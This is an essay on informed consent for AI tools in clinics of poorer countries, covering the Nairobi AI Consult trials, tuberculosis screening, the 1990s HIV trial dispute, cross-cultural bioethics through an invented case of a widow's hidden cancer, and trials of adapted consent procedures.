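AI Consult, the assistant that reduced errors at the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, differs from the screening tools because a clinician sees every patient anyway. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. The software checks their notes as they type and displays a green, yellow or red signal, and they must acknowledge a red one before continuing. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer who thought a baby's fever came from a cold until the software prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

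Two studies of the tool handled consent very differently. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) relied on the clinics' general consent form, which lets researchers use anonymous data and make follow-up calls. The study excluded the 22% of 52,409 eligible visits made by patients who had not agreed to the form. The form covered the use of data but did not give patients a way to be seen without the software. The ethics committee decided that the study needed no further consent because the data were routine and the research did not change anyone's care. Korom and colleagues did ask clinicians for specific written consent for an anonymous survey about the tool.

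*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 clinical officers had the tool and 51 did not. Between April and July 2025, research assistants told patients before the consultation that clinicians would use an electronic tool incorporating AI, and asked for written consent. This matches the last row of the table, where someone other than the clinician gives the explanation. Only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (3%) declined. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so ten minutes of IAC would nearly have doubled it.

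The team switched the tool on for each clinician, not for each patient, so a patient who declined to join the trial could probably still have seen a clinician using it.

The trial's main result weakens the scarcity argument for this tool. Agweyu and colleagues counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The plausible effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

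Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits judged that the tool improved the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. Penda's clinics were already well run, and the effect might be larger in less well-run clinics. Still, a benefit this small cannot justify keeping patients uninformed, especially when telling them takes none of the clinician's time.

Patients who are told that the tool makes care safer might also want to know about its mistakes. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* found that the tool gave actively harmful advice in 7.8% of the visits examined, and clinicians included 67 of these harmful recommendations in their final notes. In 8.0% of visits, the tool fully removed a risk that was in the clinician's own notes.

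### Does saying yes mean much when there is no alternative?

High uptake doesn't show that patients approve of a tool or need little information about it, because people compare a tool with whatever else they can get. Suppose a woman rates a doctor's examination 9 out of 10, an AI screening 4 and no test 0. She accepts the AI in a village without a doctor and turns it down in a town with one, though her opinion of it is the same in both places. Her acceptance in the village shows that she prefers the AI to no test, but it is weak evidence that the AI fits her values and expectations, which is what acceptability usually means.

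By one nurse's estimate, up to half of the Thai patients may have declined, compared with 3% in Nairobi. This probably doesn't mean that Thais dislike AI more than Kenyans do, since saying yes in Thailand could mean a trip to the hospital, while in Nairobi it meant a form and some phone calls. Interviews from a screening campaign in Manila, reported in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, also suggest that willingness to be screened may not reflect trust in the AI. People who came for an X-ray found the process convenient, but community members had mixed views about whether the software was reliable.

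Satisfaction scores have a similar weakness. In a University of Birmingham press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, one of the Nairobi researchers says the trial shows that AI can be integrated "without undermining patient trust". Satisfaction was the same in both groups, but patients never saw the software's screen and didn't know whether their clinician had it. Their answers show that the consultation felt the same, but are weak evidence of whether they trust the AI.

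A defender of the scarcity argument can reply that having only one option doesn't make consent invalid. Someone with a burst appendix has no good alternative to surgery, yet surgeons accept her consent. The American philosopher Alan Wertheimer distinguished threats, which make a person worse off if she refuses, from offers, which don't. On this view, an AI screening in a village without a doctor is an offer, and a woman who understands it can validly accept.

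This argument is right, but only within limits. The offer becomes a threat if the clinic withholds other services from people who refuse the AI, which is why WHO's experts insist that patients who refuse must not lose essential care. The argument also depends on the patient understanding the offer, so it doesn't justify telling her less.

IAC's promise of an equivalent alternative without AI remains hard to keep. The South African camps had a partial substitute, since people with symptoms gave sputum regardless of their X-ray score. A clinic could offer the same symptom-based testing to anyone who refuses the software, but it should tell them that this is not equivalent, because nearly four in five of the cases in the camps had no symptoms.

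### The dispute over HIV drug trials

Another objection is that weaker consent for poor patients is a double standard. In the 1990s there was a bitter argument in medical ethics about double standards. In 1994 a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug AZT cut transmission of HIV from mother to baby from about 25% to 8%. Women took it during pregnancy and labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. The course cost about $800 per mother and baby, far more than most African health budgets could cover.

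Researchers then tested shorter and cheaper courses in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean. In 1997 Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 16 such trials in developing countries. In 15 of them, some or all of the women received no HIV drugs, and many got a placebo instead. Lurie and Wolfe argued that more than a thousand babies would be infected needlessly, and that the researchers should have compared the short courses with the proven course. Marcia Angell, an editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated.

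The heads of two US government health agencies, Harold Varmus and David Satcher, defended the trials. They said most women in these countries received no treatment, so governments there needed to know whether a short course was better than nothing. A placebo trial would answer that quickly, they argued, whereas a comparison with the long course might show only that the short one was somewhat worse. In early 1998 a placebo trial in Thailand found that a short course halved transmission, and the American sponsors stopped using placebos in similar trials. The result helped make treatment affordable. There is still disagreement about whether a trial without a placebo could have produced the same knowledge.

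Both sides of that dispute were arguing about *care*, and whether researchers must give the best treatment in the world or the best that local people would otherwise get. Varmus and Satcher's reasoning applies quite well to using AI where there is no radiologist, because nobody is withholding a specialist who could be there, and a tool that would be second-best in Berlin can be a clear improvement in a Lesotho village.

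This argument applies poorly to information. The defence of the placebo trials rested on the fact that poor countries could not afford $800 a patient, whereas telling a woman that a computer will read her X-ray takes about a minute. The trials' defenders also did not claim that the women could be told less. When a *New York Times* reporter interviewed participants in Ivory Coast in 1997 and found that some had not understood what they were taking, this was considered a scandal.

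The double-standard objection can also apply to those who make it. In 2020 the news site STAT reported that some American hospitals used software to predict which patients would get worse, without telling the patients. A Nairobi clinic that had to collect a signature for a similar background tool would face a higher standard than those hospitals did. Treating patients consistently might mean giving them more notice in both the United States and Kenya.

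### Who made care scarce?

Governments and donors help create the shortage of care that the argument for weaker consent takes as given. Low's report describes patients who reach a South African clinic with symptoms and leave without a test, so distance alone can't explain the shortage. A single decision abroad can also make care scarce, as when the United States dismantled its aid agency in 2025.

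Proper disclosure costs little compared with the screening itself. At the TB TRIAGE+ trial's cost of $20 per person, screening 40 people in a day costs $800. Paying a local helper a hypothetical $20 a day to brief the people waiting would add 2.5%. A ministry that buys the software, sets ten-minute appointments and hires no helper has chosen not to inform patients, so it can't cite lack of time as a reason.

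A health worker may reasonably keep her explanation short when 40 people are waiting. She did not write the budget, and refusing to screen a patient who has tuberculosis today until the government hires more staff would punish the patient for the government's failure. This argument is a much weaker defence for whoever planned the health worker's day, because they could have planned it differently.

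AI adopted as a stopgap could also become permanent. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* presents software as a way to do without radiologists on site, which is a great advantage where there are none. But a government might then see less reason to train any. Patients who accepted the AI for lack of an alternative would continue to have none, and there would be no radiologists to notice a badly set threshold.

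### The emergency exception

Western medical ethics does not require consent in all circumstances. Doctors in most Western countries may treat an unconscious accident victim at once, and the law usually presumes that she would have agreed. Defenders of the scarcity argument can cite this exception as proof that urgency already outranks consent in the West, but its conditions are strict, and patients waiting for screening meet few of them.

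| Usual condition | Unconscious accident victim | Adult in a tuberculosis screening queue |
|---|---|---|
| The patient can't decide | Met | Not met; she can answer a question |
| Waiting to ask would risk death or serious harm | Met | Not met for a delay of a minute; a missed diagnosis is dangerous, but over weeks or months |
| Nobody who may decide for her can be reached in time | Often met | Irrelevant, because she can decide |
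| She is not known to have refused | Usually met | Unknown until someone asks |

The emergency exception to consent exists because the patient cannot choose. Patients waiting in the queue can still choose, although the clinic is short of time. The Nairobi trial made the same distinction in practice, excluding patients who needed immediate stabilisation and asking everyone else for consent.

Even in emergencies, doctors who treat a patient without consent must explain what they did once the patient can understand it. Since 1996, American rules have allowed some emergency research without individual consent, but researchers must first consult the community where it will take place and announce the study publicly. Briefing a village before the X-ray van arrives would follow the same logic without taking time from appointments.

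Ordinary Western disclosure rules give the scarcity argument better support. Doctors don't explain the software in a blood analyser before they use it. In Britain, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2015, they have to disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant. A patient whose chest X-ray is read by AI would probably want to know that a computer reads the image and can miss disease or raise a false alarm, that a flag means a sputum test, and that she can say no. A health worker can say this in a minute. A patient in Lesotho who hears it has been told about as much as the British rule would require, so a short explanation need not be an inferior standard for the poor. IAC's twelve questions go well beyond that, and a clinic with a long queue can drop most of them without wronging anyone.

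Urgency doesn't apply to one part of consent, the reuse of the patient's data. Citro, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening the TB response with artificial intelligence and the right to health* that AI brings risks to privacy as well as faster diagnosis. Members of tuberculosis patients' organisations in Ukraine and Indonesia co-wrote the letter. The patient needs her X-ray read today, but her diagnosis doesn't depend on whether a company may train a model on the image. The clinic can ask her about that when she comes back for her result.

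## If values differ between cultures, does that change what patients are owed?

A long queue may excuse a shorter explanation in any country, but critics of Western frameworks also argue from differences in values. They say that people in some places care less about privacy or about deciding alone, so clinics there owe them less of either.

### The missing premise

This argument draws a conclusion about what clinics should do from what people think, so it needs a premise connecting the two. At least three premises could do this.

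| Premise | What a clinic should then do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics owe patients whatever most people in their culture value | Follow the majority | Patients in the minority lose a protection they want |
| Clinics owe each patient what she herself wants | Ask her | A survey of her country can't answer for her |
| Clinics owe a protection because it serves some interest, which may be weaker in some places | Find out what the protection does for people there | Someone has to show that they don't need it |

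A survey can justify a rule for everyone only if what most people accept determines what everyone is owed, and that is hard to believe. Most people accept websites' privacy notices without reading them, so they presumably care little about what the notices say, but nobody concludes from this that hospitals may publish their records.

In *Data Ethics in the Era of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, Djiberou Mahamadou, Ochasi and Altman (2024) write that privacy and confidentiality "may have less moral significance" in African communitarian settings, because relatives have a stake in one another's health. This argument rests on the relatives' interests. Relatives who will pay for a patient's treatment and nurse her have a reason to know about it that an insurer lacks, so the argument loosens confidentiality within the family but not outside it.

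But they also suggest that an average African might not put autonomy first if the family and community benefit, and conclude that clinical AI must align with communitarian values. This inference relies on the majority premise. It is hard to reconcile with another of their conclusions, that every patient should be able to decline the use of AI, because they don't make this depend on how many Africans want to decline.

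Arguments for non-Western ethics can also be missing a premise. In *Exploring diverse ethics*, Wareham points out that the scarcity of African theories in global debates does not by itself justify giving them more weight. He adds the premise that relying so heavily on Western theories is a serious problem for both moral knowledge and ethics.

### A secret about cancer

An invented case makes the main positions easier to compare. A 68-year-old widow has a chest X-ray after a fall. Software marks a small spot the doctor was not looking for, and further tests show an early lung cancer that surgeons could probably remove. Her son lives with her and will pay for the operation. He asks the doctor to tell her that the operation will clear up an old infection, because he fears that the word "cancer" would make her give up. Nobody has asked her how much she wants to know. The hospital's system will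 send the report to her phone on Friday unless somebody stops it.

The AI matters to the case in two ways. It found the cancer before she had symptoms, so she has no reason to doubt the story about an infection. And because the report goes out automatically, the doctor can't simply put off the decision.

### Universal principles

WHO's experts conceded that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's principles are not universally accepted. Beauchamp and Childress hold that everyone committed to morality shares some general norms, such as telling the truth, keeping promises and helping people in danger. They call these norms the common morality. The norms are too general to settle what a doctor should do, so societies and professions *specify* them by adding who, when and how. "Tell the truth" might become "tell patients their diagnosis unless they ask you not to". Another society may specify it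 differently, as long as its version still serves the general norm.

In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, Beauchamp and Childress treat making decisions as a patient's right, not a duty. The widow may therefore leave the decisions to her son, and the doctor would respect her autonomy by going along with that. But he has to ask her, because he can't infer her wishes from her ethnic background or her son's request.

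The agreement may be true only by definition. If a defender can say that anyone who rejects a shared norm is not committed to morality, no society could ever be a counter-example. Herissone-Kelly (2022), in *How to Deal with Counter-Examples to Common Morality Theory*, examines how the theory's defenders should treat apparent counter-examples. Agreement on general norms may also leave the dispute unresolved. The son and the doctor can both believe in telling the truth and still disagree about whether the doctor owes it to the widow or to the family.

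In *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics*, Childress and Beauchamp (2021) argue that critics misunderstand their theory when they deny that a common morality exists and claim that searching for one limits diversity and prevents moral change. Societies can revise how they apply shared norms, so a common norm of honesty doesn't permanently fix how doctors deliver bad news. Childress has also debated the principles with Ruiping Fan in a Chinese medical ethics journal.

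Ruth Macklin, another American philosopher, uses universal principles to judge customs. According to Laurie and Grodin's (2000) review of her book *Against Relativism*, her main argument is that without general principles, nobody has a systematic way to justify criticising a custom or calling a change in it progress. She doesn't conclude that every society must behave alike. She distinguishes universalism, which holds that the same principles apply everywhere, from moral absolutism, which holds that rules have no exceptions.

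In *Ethical Relativism in a Multicultural Society* (1998), Macklin argues that we must judge case by case which values are relative to a culture and which rest on a universal principle. Doctors could reasonably differ across cultures in whether they break bad news bluntly or through hints. But letting a patient learn the purpose of her own operation seems to rest on respect for persons, a principle for which Macklin finds evidence in most of the cultures she discusses.

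Laurie and Grodin regret that she assumes these principles instead of defending them. This weakness matters less for the cutting of girls' genitals, which opens their review, because almost any account of what is good for a person counts it as a serious harm. It matters more for the widow, whose son could accept the principle of respect for persons and reply that he respects his mother by sparing her the fear.

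### Two principles of autonomy

Fan rejects the assumption that Beauchamp, Childress and Macklin share, since he holds in *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* that the Western and East Asian principles of autonomy have no common content. If we remove everything on which the two principles differ, such as who decides and whose idea of the good counts, we are left with something like "the right people should decide". A doctor can't work out from that whether to speak to the mother or the son.

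On Fan's principle, the doctor may go along with the son as long as the son protects his mother's medical interests, as he does by paying for an operation that would probably cure her. But in *Which Confucianism?*, replying to the philosopher Ho Chuen Kwan, Fan gives both the individual and the family a veto on important individual matters. He presents this as a middle way between individual determination and domination by parents.

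The veto is hard to reconcile with the son's request. The widow could still refuse the operation, but she would be weighing its risks against an old infection instead of a cancer that will kill her. If she refuses for that reason, the lie defeats its own purpose. If she agrees, she has only declined to veto an operation for an infection, when the one proposed is for cancer.

Kwan denies that family determination is Confucian. He reads the classical ideal of harmony as peaceful cooperation between people with different moral personalities, which doesn't require them to agree. He argues that in Confucian teaching, people should do what they believe is right rather than what their relatives want. He adds that people can have a right to decide for themselves without being isolated from their families. Fan answers that Kwan reads the tradition through liberal individualism. Fan admits that his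 own principle is not directly in the classical texts, but thinks that the wider importance of the family in Confucian teaching supports it.

A doctor who wants to follow "the Confucian view" therefore has to choose between at least two Confucian views. In *對自主的再思考*, a Taiwanese ethicist also fears that contrasting East and West will turn into a strict choice between patient and family. The widow might want to hear the truth with her son sitting beside her.

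### Ubuntu as a theory of right action

Most writing on Ubuntu describes a way of life, but Thaddeus Metz, an American-trained philosopher in Johannesburg, tried to turn it into a general principle that could compete with Western theories. In a chapter of Ukpokolo's *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017), he begins with 12 moral judgments. Africans and Westerners share six of them, such as that it is wrong to deceive people or to break a promise for a small gain. The other six are more common in sub-Saharan Africa, such as that a community should seek consensus instead of outvoting a minority, and should reconcile offenders with their victims instead of punishing for punishment's sake. Metz then checks which reading of Ubuntu best explains all 12.

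| An action is right if it… | Metz's objection |
|---|---|
| respects human life | This can't easily explain why a lie is wrong when it harms nobody's life |
| improves other people's well-being | This would allow secret theft or discrimination for the greater good |
| improves well-being without violating rights | Seeking consensus and keeping traditions can be inefficient ways to raise well-being |
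| makes the agent more fully human through others | This might allow someone to kill for a kidney so that she can go on helping people |
| supports groups whose survival is under threat | This leaves out duties unrelated to poverty, such as keeping promises |
| produces harmony and reduces discord | This is the best candidate, but too vague as it stands |

Metz defines harmony as the combination of two relationships, shared identity and good-will. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we" and work together towards common ends. They show good-will when they care about each other's welfare for the other's sake. He points out that members of the party that enforced apartheid shared an identity, so shared identity alone can't make a relationship morally valuable.

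Whether this principle permits the doctor to lie to the widow depends on what makes an action right. If an action is right because it produces harmony, the doctor might justify the lie by arguing that it will keep mother and son close. Metz recognizes this problem and suggests forbidding people to use division or ill-will as a means to harmony. Metz's *An African Theory of Bioethics* instead calls an action right if it respects communal relationships, which rules out the lie. A doctor shares a way of life with his patient only if he is open with her about what they are doing and she takes part willingly. Metz considers coercion and deception unfriendly, even when they serve a friendly end.

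Metz treats confidentiality differently from consent. Many African philosophers think relatives have a stake in knowing about a patient's illness and discussing its treatment, because they have heavy duties to help her. On Metz's view, the doctor might be justified in telling the son, but would still have to tell the mother.

Several philosophers doubt that the theory can do what Metz wants. Oyowe (2013) argues that a theory that puts communal harmony first cannot ground individual rights. Under such a theory, the widow's protection against the lie would depend on the value of certain relationships and not simply on her being a person. In *Ubuntu as a moral theory and human rights in South Africa*, Metz (2011) maintains that his interpretation makes room for individual freedom, and he offers a new conception of human dignity based on it.

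Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, objects that Metz refuses to base morality on metaphysics, yet relies on it himself when he derives people's moral status from certain properties they have. She asks whether he rejects only African metaphysics. Metz deliberately left God and the ancestors out of the foundations of his theory, although many Africans would put them there.

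The case for the theory also depends on the judgments Metz began with. In the chapter, he claims only that it is the African theory best supported by those judgments, not that it is true. One is that people have some obligation to marry and have children, so an African who rejects that judgment has less reason to accept the theory.

### Agreement without a shared foundation

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, hopes that societies can agree on norms of conduct while disagreeing about why the norms are right. He takes the idea from the American philosopher John Rawls, who called such an agreement an "overlapping consensus". The doctor, the son and a hospital committee might all accept that nobody should have an operation after being told something false about its purpose. One might appeal to autonomy, another to the relationship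 between doctor and patient, and a third to the fear that patients will stop believing their doctors.

Taylor separates the Western tradition of rights into a legal form and a philosophy of the individual, because a society might adopt either without the other. The legal form makes a practical difference. A rule against lying to the widow gives her little she can use herself, but with a *right* to the truth she can demand it, or waive the right and let her son deal with the doctor. A right that she may waive leaves more room for family decisions than critics of Western individualism tend to suggest.

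Taylor admits that it is unclear what the consensus would be about. The Japanese scholar Yasuaki Onuma objected that even "human dignity", a supposedly neutral term, belongs to the same Western philosophy as human rights. He proposed spiritual and material "well-being" instead, which Taylor thinks may be too vague. Taylor also suspects that societies would have to modify both the legal forms and the philosophy before they could agree.

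Metz gives another reason for doubt. The bioethicists Cheryl Macpherson and Ruth Macklin asked him why different justifications should matter if they all lead to informed consent. He replied that the justification affects how strong the right is, when it applies and what should happen after someone violates it. A doctor who lied to the widow might deserve punishment on a Kantian view, while Metz would first want him to repair the relationship. An agreement on norms could therefore break down in the hard cases where people most need it.

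Moral relativism can refer to three claims. The first is that moral beliefs differ between cultures, which nobody in this debate disputes. The second is that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a culture, so no standard stands above cultures. The third, normative relativism, is that outsiders ought not to judge or interfere with a culture that has different norms. Only the third directly implies that the doctor should follow local custom, and the fact that beliefs differ doesn't prove it.

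Relativism is appealing because everyone forms their moral views within some culture, and people have often mistaken their own customs for universal truths. In *The Truth in Ethical Relativism*, LaFollette (1991) agrees that ethics is relative in important respects but denies that this makes it merely subjective. Critics object that relativists would have to call slavery just in a slave society. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, most relativists reply that people can criticise such practices without a non-relative foundation. They might, for example, appeal to other values in the same society.

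Normative relativism has a deeper problem, which the philosopher Bernard Williams described in 1972. The rule "respect every culture's norms" applies to all cultures, so anyone who asserts it has accepted a universal principle. Kiran Raj Pandey comes close to this problem in his essay for HAINet. He describes ethics as a community's value judgement at a given time, but also says that nobody may force a harmful technology on people. If ethics were only a community's judgement, that prohibition would hold only in communities that had adopted it.

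### Where the verdicts meet

Few of these philosophers discuss a case exactly like the widow's, so most of the verdicts below are inferences from their principles.

| Position | May the doctor tell the son first? | May he tell the widow it is an infection? | What if she had asked her son to handle bad news? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauchamp and Childress; Macklin | Only with her permission | No; he should ask what she wants to know | Speak to the son |
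| Fan | Yes | Yes, while the son protects her medical interests | Speak to the son |
| Metz | Probably | No | Speak to the son |
| Taylor | Depends on the norms people can agree on | Depends on the same norms | Probably speak to the son, since she can waive a right |
| Normative relativism | If her culture allows it | If her culture allows it | If her culture allows it |

The disagreements aren't simply between Western and non-Western views. Metz's African theory is close to Fan's on confidentiality and close to the American principles on deception. None of the views in the table gives much reason to defend Friday's automatic message, because it would give a frightening result to a woman alone with her phone before anyone has asked what she or her family wants.

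A hospital could avoid many of these disputes by following Blackhall and colleagues' advice to ask each patient, and by asking in private before the X-ray. Asking then can't hint at a diagnosis, because nobody has a result yet. Fan's principle allows the question but doesn't require it. The dispute remains for patients like the widow, whom nobody asked in time, and Fan is largely alone in allowing the lie in those cases.

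### Who speaks for a culture?

Any judgement that depends on a culture's values assumes that somebody knows what they are. The son may have grown up in another country and hold more traditional views than his mother, or he may be afraid of the conversation. Metz describes the values he calls African as "tendencies, not essences", and excludes some of the continent's peoples, such as the Arabs of North Africa. He defends the label by comparing it with "Western", which people use for Kant's ethics even though small-town England is very different from Rome. The label is a reasonable way to describe a theory, but a doctor can't learn anything about a particular patient from it.

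Rulers have their own reasons to describe a culture as united. Taylor mentions Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, who saw Western legal culture as dangerously individualistic. Lee made his case in a 1994 interview in *Foreign Affairs*. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident who later became president, replied in the same journal that Asia had its own democratic traditions. In 1993 Asian governments issued a declaration in Bangkok that stressed regional differences in human rights, while Asian activists meeting there declared that universal rights had roots in many cultures. A framework that took "Asian values" only from the governments would have left out the activists.

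Western societies aren't uniformly individualist either. Metz notes that some Western philosophy resembles his view, including the ethics of care, which gives personal relationships a central place. Western medical practice has also changed. In 1961 Donald Oken reported that 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In 1979 Dennis Novack and colleagues found that 97% of doctors at another American hospital preferred to tell them. Telling the patient became normal within a generation, so it can hardly be an ancient feature of Western culture that other societies can't share.

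### Condescension and colonial authority

Some critics find it condescending to call privacy or consent Western, because this suggests that other people neither want nor need them. Metz met a mild version of this attitude when Macpherson and Macklin wrote that they had expected an African theory to reject the individualistic account of consent and bring in the family, and were surprised that his did not. The women in Lahore who deleted their chats would have had a similar complaint against a designer who assumed they had no use for privacy.

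The charge of condescension is effective against outsiders who infer what a person wants from a cultural label. It is weaker against Fan or Pandey, who are writing about societies they know well. It also can't show that they are mistaken, because a condescending claim may still be true, so critics also need evidence or arguments against the claim itself.

Others make the opposite charge, that universal principles repeat colonial authority. Maccaro (2026), in *Algorithmic ethics and healthcare pluralism*, argues that ethics frameworks written in rich countries treat those countries' institutions and values as universal. She draws partly on four field studies in Benin between 2016 and 2024, but stresses that Benin doesn't represent a uniform Global South. Nurses there who assessed children with malaria relied more on parents' accounts, earlier illnesses and recent travel than on an imported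 triage app, which couldn't take this information into account. Maccaro worries that such tools will push local judgement aside.

Even people who try to give African values more weight can be accused of cultural imperialism. Etieyibo (2016), in *African Philosophy in the Eyes of the West*, calls Metz's presentation of Ubuntu brilliant but uses it as an example of a culturally imperialistic way of doing African philosophy. A theory can thus draw on African values and still leave Africans with little say over how others describe them.

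The charge of colonialism concerns who has the authority to make and enforce the rules, and it doesn't show that any particular rule is wrong. Colonial medicine is a poor argument against consent, because colonial doctors rarely sought it. In the 1940s and 1950s, French medical teams in Africa gave millions of injections of Lomidine, a drug against sleeping sickness, often under compulsion, and some of the injections killed people. A foreign funder who requires a signed form without consulting anyone in the district repeats the colonial habit of deciding from a distance, and so does a foreign developer who decides that patients there don't need to be asked.

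## How can a framework be adapted, and does adaptation work?

A framework can be adapted together with the people it will affect, so that outsiders don't decide for them. Scholars of African bioethics often recommend this, but few have done it. *Translating and Adapting Research Bioethical Principles to the African Socio-Cultural Contexts* (Njie-Carr, Senghore and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 68 papers on research ethics in Africa, selected from 7,175 records in two medical databases. Several criticised the usual principles (autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice) as a poor fit for African societies. Three papers, all from South Africa, applied an ethical framework to a real problem, such as the care of older people. None had adapted the Western principles to an African setting.

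The gap is narrower than this suggests. The search covered only papers in English, and the reviewers often disagreed about how to classify them. Njie-Carr and colleagues looked for changes to principles, whereas researchers in Ethiopia and the Gambia had already changed consent procedures and tested the changes in trials.

Njie-Carr and colleagues propose a model, SCREM, that keeps the Western principles at the centre. It surrounds them with six themes from the 68 papers, such as language and respect for tradition, and four scales of national culture by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. They leave validation to future research. The scales are the weak point, because Hofstede designed them to study behaviour at work and few researchers have checked them in Africa. A team that assumed "high power distance" (deference to leaders) throughout the continent would start with the elders in Ibadan,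 although none of the women in the breast cancer study there had consulted an elder.

Baka and colleagues interviewed researchers and innovators, who described more practical obstacles. They said imported frameworks did not fit local health systems, and one participant, who had no national law to follow, said, "I have come up with my principles." Participants wanted developers to design AI with local communities, and some said that meant approaching chiefs and opinion leaders first. They also warned that participation becomes a token gesture if people get no training. But Baka and colleagues recruited mainly through one Canadian funder and interviewed no one as a patient, so the interviews are good evidence of what developers believe but weak evidence that jointly designed tools work better.

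### Five things to change

Each kind of adaptation suits a different reason for a norm's failure to transfer.

| What changes | When it helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | People understand a term differently | The translation is accurate but still means little to patients |
| The procedure | Clinics lack the time, staff or written materials the original assumes | Shortcuts outlast the shortage |
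| The ranking of principles | People put the norms in a different order | The patient's own protections fall to the bottom |
| The ethical starting point | The reasons behind the norm don't convince people | Nobody agrees on what the local ethic requires |
| Who has authority over the framework | Outsiders can't tell which problem they face | Leaders speak mainly for themselves |

The most common change is to the *wording*. *Measuring the performance of computer vision artificial intelligence to interpret images*, a study of AI that reads HIV self-tests in Kenyan pharmacies, offered consent forms in English, Dholuo and Kiswahili. But the main Gambian languages have no standard written form, so research staff there usually interpret an English document aloud, and each patient hears a slightly different version.

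National guidance can also differ less from international guidance than its origin suggests. The Indian Council of Medical Research, a government agency, published ten principles for AI in healthcare in 2023, including autonomy, privacy, accountability and fairness. Most correspond to one of WHO's six principles. The council's general research guidelines of 2017 do address a local practice. Under them, researchers may need a community's permission but must still get each person's consent. The African Union's AI strategy of 2024 calls for an approach centred on African needs, but it doesn't bind developers.

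*Procedure* can change while a project is being prepared. In a rapid ethical assessment, researchers spend about six weeks interviewing people and observing local life before they recruit anyone, then revise the consent process to fit what they learn. *Preparing for and Executing a Randomised Controlled Trial of Podoconiosis Treatment* (Negussie, Addissie and colleagues, 2016) describes one in northern Ethiopia. The team interviewed 14 researchers, experts and leaders and held group discussions with 80 people, some of whom had podoconiosis, a painful swelling of the legs.

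*Leveraging Responsible, Explainable, and Local Artificial Intelligence Solutions for Clinical Public Health* (Kong, Akpudo and colleagues, 2023) presents REL-AI4GS, a framework that extends adaptation to the software. Its central rules must be responsible, explainable and locally relevant. Developers apply them at five stages, from collecting data to monitoring results, and involve the people affected throughout. The framework grew out of a project in which African and Canadian researchers modelled COVID-19. When they moved their South African models to Botswana, they re-weighted them for differences in population and illness.

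Kong and colleagues report lessons from the project but don't compare it with projects run differently. Local data collection also doesn't guarantee privacy. Community health workers visited homes to gather data on people who never went to a clinic, and some of those people may not have wanted a neighbour to record their health.

*Justice in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (Ochasi, Djiberou Mahamadou and Altman, 2024) re-ranks the principles, giving priority to justice and with it the common good, solidarity and sustainability. On this ranking, a hospital system could be accurate, private and fully explained and still fail because it reached only city patients or used scarce electricity and water. This usefully corrects frameworks such as IAC that consider one patient at a time. But a ranking also needs a rule for conflicts, for example when the common good would benefit from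 the records of a patient who has refused to share them.

Two proposals start from Ubuntu, a local ethic. Odero and colleagues set out four principles for health research with AI: communalism and openness, harmony and support, community empowerment, and community-oriented decisions. Under these principles, researchers should begin a study only if the infrastructure exists to share the resulting technology fairly, which is stricter than most Western rules. Community leaders, as well as participants, may have to approve a study. Odero and colleagues admit that Ubuntu doesn't settle who belongs to "the community", and that some ethnic groups have historically treated outsiders as less than fully human. This could affect a migrant farm worker at a tuberculosis clinic, for example.

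Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues' proposal for health data covers ownership and profit as well as consent. They want institutions to treat data gathered with public money as a public good and to make sure the patients who supplied it benefit. They are less clear about consent. In one passage they say that permission from village leaders may be enough for research, and in another they describe it as a protection added to the individual's consent. A developer could cite the first passage to justify not asking patients for their consent.

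*Sharing authority* means that local people can reject or rewrite the rules. The experts Oguine and colleagues interviewed wanted communities to help write the rules for AI and to control their own data. Canada's First Nations did this when they wrote the OCAP principles. Most participatory design gives people less power. The students in the Lahore workshops influenced a menstrual health chatbot, but the researchers decided what to build. Such workshops are still valuable because participants notice things designers miss, as the Indian partner organisation did when it warned that red would suggest danger.

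### Two trials of adapted consent

Two African trials compared an adapted consent procedure with a standard one. Addissie, Abay and colleagues (2016), in *Cluster randomized trial assessing the effects of rapid ethical assessment*, worked with 300 pregnant women in northern Ethiopia who were being invited to join another team's study of the virus that causes cervical cancer. A rapid assessment found that many people confused research with treatment, disliked signing forms and were uneasy with male interviewers. In one district, Addissie's team therefore used shorter sentences, local terms and examples, invited questions after each section, and accepted spoken consent. In the other district, women heard the standard form and signed it. Both versions took about ten minutes.

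| Result | Adapted | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to take part | 88.7% | 80.7% |
| Came back two weeks later | 85.7% | 70.3% |
| Average score for understanding | 73.1% | 45.2% |
| Knew they could stop at any time | 81.6% | 20.0% |
| Knew they would not get their test results | 76.3% | 15.3% |
| Knew that only the study team would see their health information | 65.8% | 81.2% |
| Reported no pressure to agree | 95.6% | 76.5% |

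These are large gains, and a higher return rate would be especially valuable in tuberculosis screening. But the adapted version did worse on who would see the women's health information, which would be a serious fault in a briefing on AI.

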